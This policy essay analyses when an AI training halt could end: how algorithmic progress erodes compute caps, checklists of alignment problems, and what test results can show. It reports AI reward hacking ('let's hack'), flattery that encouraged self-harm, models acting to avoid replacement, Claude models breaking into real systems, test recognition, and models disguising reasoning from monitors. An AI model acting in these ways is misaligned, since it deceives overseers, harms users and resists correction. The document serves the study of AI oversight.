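Some research advances both alignment and capabilities. Christiano pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was meant to help with alignment, but it also helped turn systems that only continued a text into useful chatbots. The methods in *Aligning Autoresearch* are supposed to make research agents both more capable and better aligned. Some opponents of a pause conclude that alignment research cannot flourish while capability research is on hold. But people who fear capability breakthroughs enough might want to stop most alignment research too. That would leave little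 besides pure theory and human enhancement as ways to end the halt.

If existing models proved too weak for the research, governments could allow one stronger model under close guard. MIRI's draft lets officials exempt particular activities from the training limits, though either the United States or China could veto an exemption. Someone would have to decide that the new model was safe enough to train while alignment was still unsolved. A next-step condition requires the same judgement, so it would have replaced the full-solution condition for at least one training run.

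Governments could also monitor safety research that might raise capability and keep the results secret. This would make it harder for a rival or a secret project to use the results, but also harder for other scientists to check them. Both MIRI's conditions and the *Statement on Superintelligence* require broad scientific agreement before the halt can end, and agreement that a method works would be hard to reach if most scientists were not allowed to see it.

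## How algorithmic progress during a pause raises the bar

A halt that caps the size of training runs does not stop algorithmic progress. If researchers keep finding better methods, the largest permitted run will produce a more capable system every year.

Forecasters measure this with effective compute, the computing power a run would have needed with the methods of some starting year. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP that takes place *t* years into the halt is worth

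*C* × *g*ᵗ

of the starting year's FLOP. A capability that first took *C* FLOP then needs only *C* / *g*ᵗ. "Methods" includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

### MIRI's limits after five years

The best-known estimate of *g* comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Carlsmith reports their finding that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rounds this to a reduction by a factor of three each year.

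If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, puts today's large training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP. So within five years, developers could match today's frontier without breaking the ban. They could match DeepSeek-R1, which used four times the permitted compute, in about 15 months.

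The rule requiring approval for runs above 10²² FLOP would also weaken. After about 4.2 years of algorithmic progress, a run below that threshold could produce a system as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, and nobody would have to report it. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes an illegal run impractical. With 4.2 years of better methods, the same chips could produce an equally capable system in about a week.

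Scher and colleagues set the upper limit below the level they consider dangerous partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. How long the buffer lasts depends on how much compute a dangerous system would take today and how fast training methods improve. If it would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, a run at the limit could produce one after 6.3 years if methods become three times as efficient each year, or after three years if they become ten times as efficient each year.

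### Newer estimates

Most newer estimates are higher than threefold, partly because they cover more than pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models on a common capability scale. It finds a yearly gain of about fivefold based on Meta's first Llama models and fourfold based on Llama 2, with uncertainty of up to tenfold in both cases.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability fell over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

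Results for single capability levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but both thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

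Ho has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the true figure is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He warns that the evidence is "pretty shoddy." His earlier work assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

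Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. Catch-up can be especially fast because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation does not make a small model more capable than its teachers. Under a halt, permitted models might therefore approach today's frontier within a year or two and then improve more slowly, because nobody could train a larger teacher.

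### Whether the gains depend on scale

A threefold yearly gain may also be too high an estimate if training runs have stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without each of the past decade's main algorithmic inventions and compared the computing power needed to reach the same performance.

Most of the inventions helped little, and together they cut the compute needed for training by less than tenfold. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the larger runs of 2023. They attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the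 transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

On this view, much of the apparent steady flow of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more effective as companies spent more on training. Forethought applies the findings to 2017 to 2025 and calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold along the path companies took, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The computing power needed would then have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would work better than MIRI expects, and that banning research is less necessary.

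Limits on computing power could also make new ideas harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found researchers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest past advances. An idea that works well only in large runs may look useless in a small experiment.

The evidence is limited, though. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated their results to runs 100,000 times bigger. They did not test better data or reinforcement learning, and models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. MIRI's upper limit is also high, about 77 times the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use for a 2023 training run, so researchers could still discover and test many ideas that help only at scale.

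The estimates give MIRI's limits very different lifetimes:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after five years | Time until today's 10²⁴ needs less than 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, with runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 to 3.3 years |
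| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 2 years |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 years |

The five-year figures in the last two rows are probably far too high for a halt, because they depend on catch-up continuing beyond today's frontier. The shorter times in the last column are more plausible, because stronger models already exist for developers to copy.

### AI systems that do the research

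All these estimates describe progress made mostly by people, but existing models can now do some of the research, even during a halt. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Running models is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how fast from the prices of models that anyone can download and run, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports the result as about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a fixed stock of chips could run about 243 times as many AI researchers of the same quality.

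Whether such progress would speed up or slow down depends on the returns to research. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If *r* is above 1, each improvement allows enough extra AI research that the next one takes less time. If *r* is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last. Existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

Ho thinks faster software progress makes an intelligence explosion more likely but the need for larger training runs makes it less likely, and he leans towards thinking it won't happen. Another Epoch AI report argues that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining results. A halt would test these arguments directly, because AI systems would keep doing research while the size of training runs stayed fixed.

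### What happens to the resumption condition

Suppose governments halt frontier training in 2027 and plan to resume with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They write a condition that would make the system from that run safe enough, and researchers meet it in 2032. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2032 is equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2027 methods. It will produce a more capable system than governments planned for, which needs stronger assurance, so meeting the old condition may no longer be enough.

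The system the condition was written for would now take only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Under MIRI's limits, a developer could train it with ordinary approval before anyone had met the condition for ending the halt.

Methods whose gains depend on scale make the first large run after a pause harder to predict. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three in the permitted runs might cut it by much more in a run a hundred times larger, just as the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An official who measured progress only under the cap could therefore underestimate the jump when larger runs resume.

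Developers outside the halt catch up while it lasts. Carlsmith calculates from the 8-month halving time that a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, these times would shrink to one year and two years. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a halt, but automated research could speed it up. Alignment researchers have to finish before an outsider can build the system they are trying to make safe.

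### Stockpiled chips

The jump when training resumes would be even larger if chip factories kept working during the pause. MIRI's draft allows this as long as inspectors track the chips. Plan A goes further and deliberately builds up computing power while governments hold back better methods, so that developers have enough of it to use safer but less efficient designs.

Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

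Better methods would also accumulate unused, because an international body would ban the published algorithms it considered too dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once. Each country would know that a rival could win within days, which might tempt it to move first.

How much this matters depends on the risk without Plan A. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could not make things much worse. If the risk were 10% because limited computing power would have prevented an explosion, the stockpiled algorithmic progress could create a danger that did not exist before.

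Davidson doubts that a country would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy America's data centres, but America would then destroy China's, and China would probably still be behind. To stop America from quickly rebuilding, China might also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the American economy, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

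Davidson leans towards freezing hardware first and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would be reluctant to destroy existing chips and factories. But methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. More efficient systems may also reason in ways that people cannot read, which would make them harder to monitor.

Another objection to Plan A, from Forethought's work on scale, is that better methods become easier to find as training runs grow. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in a large run today. Governments would therefore struggle to hold back better methods while expanding computing power.

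### Two rates

Waiting brings the official closer to approving a run only if safety research improves faster than the requirement rises. Suppose current methods would leave the planned system failing 100 times as often as allowed, and safety research cuts the failure rate to a third each year. If the requirement stayed fixed, researchers would meet it in about 4.2 years. If better training methods made the system more capable, so that its allowed failure rate halved every year, they would need about 11 years. If the allowed rate fell to a quarter each year, they would never catch up, and after five years the system would fail about 420 times as often as allowed.

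The official can avoid this by approving a smaller run. If methods have become 243 times more efficient, cutting the run's compute by the same factor keeps its effective compute the same. Better methods then give the official no reason to regret waiting, provided nobody else uses them in a larger run.

The greater danger is that somebody does. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the official approves a run now, and *p*′ the lower chance after another year of safety research. Let *h* be the chance that the halt fails during that year, and *q* the chance of catastrophe if it does. Waiting is safer if

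*p* − *p*′ > *h* × (*q* − *p*′).

Suppose *q* is 60% and a year of research cuts the risk of an approved run by a fifth. If that risk starts at 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile as long as *h*, the chance that the halt fails that year, is below about 9%. Once the risk has fallen to 5%, the limit is about 1.8%. Algorithmic progress raises *h* over the same period, because a secret project needs fewer chips each year. A halt can therefore make people safer for several years and then make them less safe.

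The numbers are invented, but Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. He sees the difficulty of restricting algorithms as a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a halt lasting decades.

### Ways to hold the bar still

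MIRI would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the training code. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions partly because of the steady threefold trend and partly because progress can come in leaps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A new kind of AI might also need far less computing power than today's.

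Even an imperfect ban on algorithmic research could help a great deal. If it cut yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take 11 years instead of four before a training run could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs without needing approval. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

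But Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Carlsmith thinks a determined government could enforce a ban at home. Checking a rival's compliance would be much harder, because work on algorithms needs no conspicuous buildings. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years despite having joined a treaty banning such weapons. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research "extremely scary". Each country might also continue in secret because it expected the others to.

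Governments could instead lower the cap on a schedule. To cancel out threefold progress each year, MIRI's upper limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, which is low enough to need no approval under the current proposal. After two and a half years, the limit on unmonitored chips would fall from 16 H100s to one. Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. If the trend continued, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

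A schedule also requires somebody to choose the rate. If governments plan for threefold progress and the true rate is tenfold, the cap will fall too slowly. If the true rate is less than twofold, they will ban harmless training. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. By monitoring training runs, inspectors would learn how fast methods were improving.

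Limits based on capability would not need this adjustment, and Scher and colleagues would prefer them. But before training a system, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. Testing it afterwards may be too late, for the reasons Westover gives against relying on tests of finished models. A system that passes can also become more capable later. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single improvement made after pretraining often raises capability as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would.

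Another kind of limit uses breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from what is permitted to something dangerous. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement could aim for three years, so that inspectors would still have one year if the estimate were three times too long. For a given breakout time, governments could permit more capable models if they allowed fewer chips. MIRI's draft leaves existing chips in place, so breakout might be quick. Scher and colleagues think breakout could take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

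Regulators would have to forecast how fast a secret team could improve its methods, probably with AI doing much of the work. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times the effective compute of the best permitted one, and the team cannot get more chips. If its methods improve threefold a year, the team would need 4.2 years, which meets a target of at least three years. If they improve tenfold a year, it would need only two. To bring the time back up to three years, governments would have to cut the effective compute of permitted systems by another factor of ten, which could mean deleting models that people already use.

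## Splitting "alignment solved" into a checklist of research problems

A checklist of research problems would replace one vague verdict with several narrower ones. An official who cannot tell whether alignment is solved might still be able to tell whether researchers have stopped models from gaming their scores or can detect hidden aims. Different experts could judge different items, and a company refused permission to train would know what to work on. MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt and Carlsmith's definition are also lists, but they mostly describe outcomes, such as a scientific consensus or a superintelligence in safe use. This checklist would instead name problems that a laboratory could set out to solve.

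### The published lists

Researchers have published lists of such problems for a decade. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, even though people cannot check everything it throws away. While it is learning, it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

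Later lists are broader. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) named four large areas of research. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) described 18 challenges and posed more than 200 questions, each roughly big enough for a dissertation. In April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on priorities, published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated those priorities after a second meeting in May 2026.

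UK AISI sets out its own agenda in two documents. *Our priority research areas* gives the agenda two goals, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work by academic discipline.

| List | What is on it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Side effects, gaming of rewards, oversight of costly-to-check work, safe exploration, new situations | To point out problems ready for experiments |
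| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | To give the field a roadmap |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | 18 challenges in scientific understanding, technical methods, and society | To help researchers, especially new ones, choose a topic |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Risk assessment, development, control | To guide research and help scientists talk to policymakers |
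| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | The same three areas, plus societal resilience | To guide funding and international cooperation |
| UK AISI | Stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that do not try | To decide which research to fund |

Nobody wrote any of these lists as a condition for resuming training, and some of them leave things out on purpose. Anwar and colleagues prioritized problems that were not speculative, but an official deciding about superintelligence would need to consider speculative ones too. UK AISI chose areas that it thinks other safety researchers underrate, so its agenda may leave out important problems that already get plenty of attention.

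UK AISI's method is nevertheless the closest to what an official would need. Its alignment team sketches a safety case for a promising approach, looks for gaps in the argument, and tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem. If researchers filled every gap, they would have an argument for safety as well as a completed checklist. The team believes no known technical safeguards are reliable for AI beyond human level.

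### What each new list added

Amodei and colleagues did not include hidden aims among their five problems in 2016, and they mentioned shutdown only in passing. By 2021, the language model GPT-3 had learned to do arithmetic without explicit training in it, so Hendrycks and colleagues added the detection of unexpected abilities. They also thought it conceivable that models would learn to hide their behaviour from monitors. Anwar and colleagues added the problem that groups of AI agents may do harm together even if each is safe alone. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave priority to models' ability to recognise when they are being tested and to companies' growing use of AI to oversee other AI.

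Some of this growth reflects a wider idea of safety. Many additions, such as the effect of AI on jobs or society's ability to recover from misuse, have little to do with whether a system acts as its developers intend. But hidden aims, groups of agents and systems' ability to recognise tests are clearly relevant to that question. If a government had made the 2016 list its condition for training, no item would have covered how hundreds of agents organised themselves to attack Hugging Face.

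Reward gaming, oversight of work that is hard to check, and robustness in new situations were all on the 2016 list and are still open problems in the 2026 report. The 2016 list was therefore right about much of what it included, so a checklist is more useful for refusing applications than for approving them.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two counts, and the same method can roughly estimate how many problems are missing from a list. Suppose two independent teams list 12 and 10 alignment problems, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. But the estimate will be too low if the teams borrow from each other, because borrowing increases the overlap. The published lists are not independent, since Hendrycks and colleagues revised and expanded earlier work, and Song and colleagues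 drew on several previous lists, including the one by Anwar and colleagues. The method also cannot count problems that nobody can notice yet.

### A trial checklist

This trial checklist has seven items that bear directly on whether a system acts as intended.

| Item | What "solved" would mean | Could an official mark it yes or no? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals | A system that meets its stated goals does what its developers actually want | Only for a particular developer and use |
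| Preventing the gaming of rewards | The system does not earn high scores in ways its developers would reject | One serious case proves "no", but "yes" means a low enough rate |
| Overseeing work people cannot check | Overseers catch serious errors and deception in work beyond their own ability | Only up to a stated gap in ability |
| Detecting hidden aims | A check finds any dangerous aim that the system conceals | Yes for aims that researchers planted, but not for unknown ones |
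| Robustness in new situations | The system keeps behaving well in unfamiliar conditions and under attack | Only for a stated range of conditions and attacks |
| Accepting correction | The system lets people change it or switch it off, even when it could stop them | Only for the situations that researchers can test |
| Behaving well in groups | Systems that are safe alone are also safe together | Only for stated groups and tasks |

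Companies now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but a model can still learn to behave differently. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which encouraged unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Bengio and colleagues call disagreement between people about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable". An official could avoid that difficulty by asking only whether the system does what its developers and overseers intend, although they might disagree too, especially if the overseers include a regulator.

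Models still game their rewards. In 2025, one model wrote "let's hack" and then exploited flaws in how a program scored its code. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who design AI tests now count such loopholes among their main concerns. Oversight methods such as debate between AI systems might not work for superhuman systems, and nobody has verified that the overseeing AI systems are themselves aligned.

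Some of the best evidence on hidden aims is a report that a test was inconclusive. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results could not provide reliable evidence about its alignment. Some companies also examine their models' internal workings for signs of deception, but it is unclear whether the newer methods work better than much simpler ones.

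Robustness is still poor, but it has improved. A large competition found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in public use, although developers have made attacks take much more effort. This progress may have a limit. Anwar and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that the right prompt could make certain models of realistic size approximate any continuous function, so no safety training could fully protect them. The proof may not apply to real systems because it uses specially constructed models and unrealistically long prompts.

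Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models acted to avoid replacement, but do not think current models could escape human control. Correction also seems to get less attention than some other items on the checklist. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 research agendas that could help with specifying human values, but only six that could help with making systems accept shutdown or modification. As for behaviour in groups, developers do not yet train language-model agents to deal with agents that compete with or try to exploit them.

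An official could not mark any of the seven items as solved for superintelligence. Most also need a number, such as a failure rate or a gap in ability, before anyone could mark them at all. The checklist therefore replaces one undefined threshold with seven. This is still an improvement if experts can agree more easily on those seven than on a single threshold for alignment as a whole.

### Ticks that do not add up to safety

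Solving one item can make another harder to solve. Suppose a company trains a model to avoid whatever a monitor flags in its written reasoning. The monitor then flags less gaming of rewards, so the company ticks that item. But Bengio and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make monitors less reliable, because a model may learn to disguise its reasoning without changing what it does. That would make hidden aims harder to detect.

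Solutions can also fail when the setting changes. A language model is often more likely to help with a harmful request as an agent than as a chatbot. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which drive differently. Testing each checklist item separately would miss this kind of failure.

Some problems on the checklist will be marked solved when they are not. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a proof of the four colour theorem, a claim about colouring maps, that passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found a flaw. They conclude that safety methods need to hold up over time as well as win experts' approval.

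Other ticks will go out of date. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a 2050 in which people have "solved" AI's "continually evolving" safety problems, but nobody can permanently cross off a problem that keeps changing. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warns that mitigations are quickly falling further behind capabilities, so the official might have to recheck every item for each new system.

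A published test also encourages companies to work on passing it, whether or not they solve the underlying problem. Volkswagen, for example, designed cars to get around emissions tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an early attempt at a test suite for a list of safety problems, put two learning algorithms into small simulated worlds. Both learned to score well on the reward they were given, but failed when that reward did not capture what the designers wanted. The researchers could detect these failures because they had a separate standard for good behaviour. If that standard became the condition for a permit, companies would have a strong reason to train for it too.

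UK AISI wants researchers to develop tests on which scores stay flat or fall as models become more capable. A company could not pass such a test just by building a bigger model. But it could still train a model for the test, so the official would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

The researcher Wei Dai raises an objection that applies even if a company has solved every problem on its checklist. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from problems they overlook or find too obscure. Dai expects leaders to hold back a system while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving the visible problems therefore removes their reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do harm,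 and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

Dai gives examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Power that people gain through AI might corrupt their values, and AI systems might manipulate people without anyone intending it. AI systems that help with safety research might be bad at philosophy and make serious mistakes about what is valuable. These problems would all be hard to put on a checklist, and an official might not recognise them as safety problems.

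Several commenters on Dai's argument doubted that leaders wait for even the visible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". This is a good objection to Dai's account of how companies behave today, but it would be much weaker if a legal checklist forced companies to wait until they had solved the listed problems and then let them go ahead. Dai's argument is therefore more worrying under a checklist than it is today.

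Dai also considers a reply, based on Christiano's views, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can solve less visible ones. For example, learning to align current models may give researchers the knowledge and skills to align much stronger ones. This is a good reason to do the research, but not a reason to resume training once the visible problems are solved.

### How to combine the items

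Suppose that, for each of the seven items, the official is 95% confident that researchers have solved it. If the items are independent, the chance that all seven are solved is only about 70%. For 99% confidence in the whole list, the official would need about 99.86% confidence in each item. If the items are not independent, 95% confidence in each is consistent with anywhere from 65% to 95% confidence in the whole list.

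The rule for combining items matters even more when the items are scored on a scale. Suppose the pass mark is 75 out of 100, and system A scores 95 on six items and 40 on the seventh, while system B scores 80 on all seven.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Every item must pass | Refuse | Approve |
| At least five items must pass | Approve | Approve |
| The average must reach 75 | Approve, with 87 | Approve, with 80 |
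| The weakest item sets the verdict | Refuse, with 40 | Approve, with 80 |

If every item has the same pass mark, requiring all of them to pass gives the same decision as judging by the weakest item, but the weakest score also shows how far the system has to improve. Choosing A for its higher average could be a terrible mistake. If A's score of 40 is for detecting hidden aims, its other scores may mean little, because a system with hidden aims could have earned them by behaving well during the tests.

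A rule that most checklist items must pass, rather than all, makes sense only if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can block a hazard that has passed through a hole in another. But extra safeguards add little if they all miss the same dangerous actions, and a capable system with bad aims might look for those actions. The official should therefore be reluctant to let other safeguards make up for doubts about a system's aims.

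The checklist could also serve as a next-step condition, with the weakest item determining how capable the next system may be. Suppose researchers have solved six items for systems up to capability level 5, but can oversee the work of systems only up to level 3. The official could then allow training only up to level 3.

### Saying "not yet" without saying "yes"

An incomplete checklist can still be useful as a necessary condition. If nobody can safely build a superintelligence without a way to detect hidden aims, the official can refuse every application until researchers have one, even if the list omits other problems. Omissions can lead to false passes but not to false fails, so the official could reject an application based on the checklist alone but would need other evidence to approve one.

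The published lists come close to supporting this use. Song and colleagues describe technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. Anwar and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim. They call the challenges on their list foundational because assuring safety and alignment would be highly difficult without overcoming them.

A fail can be stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is solved. The checklist has a 95% chance of giving a pass if alignment is solved and a 30% chance if it is not. A pass then raises the official's estimate to about 44%, which is far too low for approval, while a fail lowers it to under 2%.

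This works only if every item is necessary. If the official insisted on protection against every possible attack, and that turned out to be impossible, the halt would never end. A longer list is more likely to include an item like this. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate research areas from a list of 105. If each area had an independent 2% chance of being unnecessary or unsolvable, a checklist of all 105 would have an 88% chance of including at least one such area, compared with 13% for a checklist of seven. An official who only wants to say "not yet" should therefore keep the list short, though avoiding false passes requires a long one.

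Companies and politicians may also treat a completed checklist as permission to proceed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests an arrangement that would help to prevent this. In a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI, staff would track reward gaming, deception and attacks on safeguards as signs of how hard alignment is. Even with good results, the developers would have to present a safety case at each checkpoint, and a board of technical experts would have the legal power to approve or refuse the next training run. Dai's warning applies to that board too. Deciding only on the basis of the problems its members can see would be very risky, because there are probably important ones that neither they nor their advisers have recognised.

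## Could anyone tell a pass from a fail?

Suppose there is a fact about whether a system is aligned well enough to approve, and the official only has to discover it before the system can do serious harm. The official would rely mainly on trials, in which testers give the system tasks and look for misbehaviour, and on the judgement of people who study the results.

### How many clean trials are enough

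If a system fails with probability *f* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *f* × *n* is about 3. After *n* clean trials, the official can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3 / *n*.

A system that passes 300 trials without a failure might still fail once in 100. To show that it fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure, all of them like real use. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million.

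The rule also holds only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, *n* clean trials show only that the rate is below 6 / *n*. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious.

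Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so dividing the 3 failures by 481 million would understate the failure rate. Only trials with a real opportunity count towards *n*. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might have shared a blind spot with the models it was checking.

### What a pass is worth

Many unsafe systems can pass even a good test if most candidates are unsafe. Suppose companies submit 1,000 systems, of which 300 are safe, and 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones pass. Then 285 safe systems and 140 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes has about a 67% chance of being safe. If 40% of the unsafe systems pass instead, that makes 280 unsafe systems, and the chance falls to about 50%.

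As with a checklist, a fail is stronger evidence than a pass, because only about 3% of the systems that fail in the first case are safe.

A pass is even weaker evidence of safety if companies can adjust a system and try again. Suppose each new version of an unsafe system is still unsafe and has an independent 20% chance of passing. Within five attempts, about 67% of the unsafe systems will pass at least once, along with practically all the safe ones. A system that passes within five attempts therefore has only about a 39% chance of being safe.

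Nobody knows any of these percentages for a real alignment test. To measure how often a test passes unsafe systems, researchers need systems they know are unsafe, and the ones they build on purpose may be easier to catch than those that arise by accident.

### Models that recognise tests

An unsafe system can also pass because it recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. Suppose a test catches 80% of the unsafe systems that don't recognise the test and none of those that do. If a quarter of unsafe systems recognise it, 40% of unsafe systems pass instead of 20%, which is the difference between the two cases above.

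Many models can tell tests from real use when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. A 2025 study they built on had found scores of up to 83% overall, and 95% when the models worked as agents.

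These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can may not think about being tested otherwise, or may not change its behaviour. The evidence on what models do unprompted is patchier. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end.

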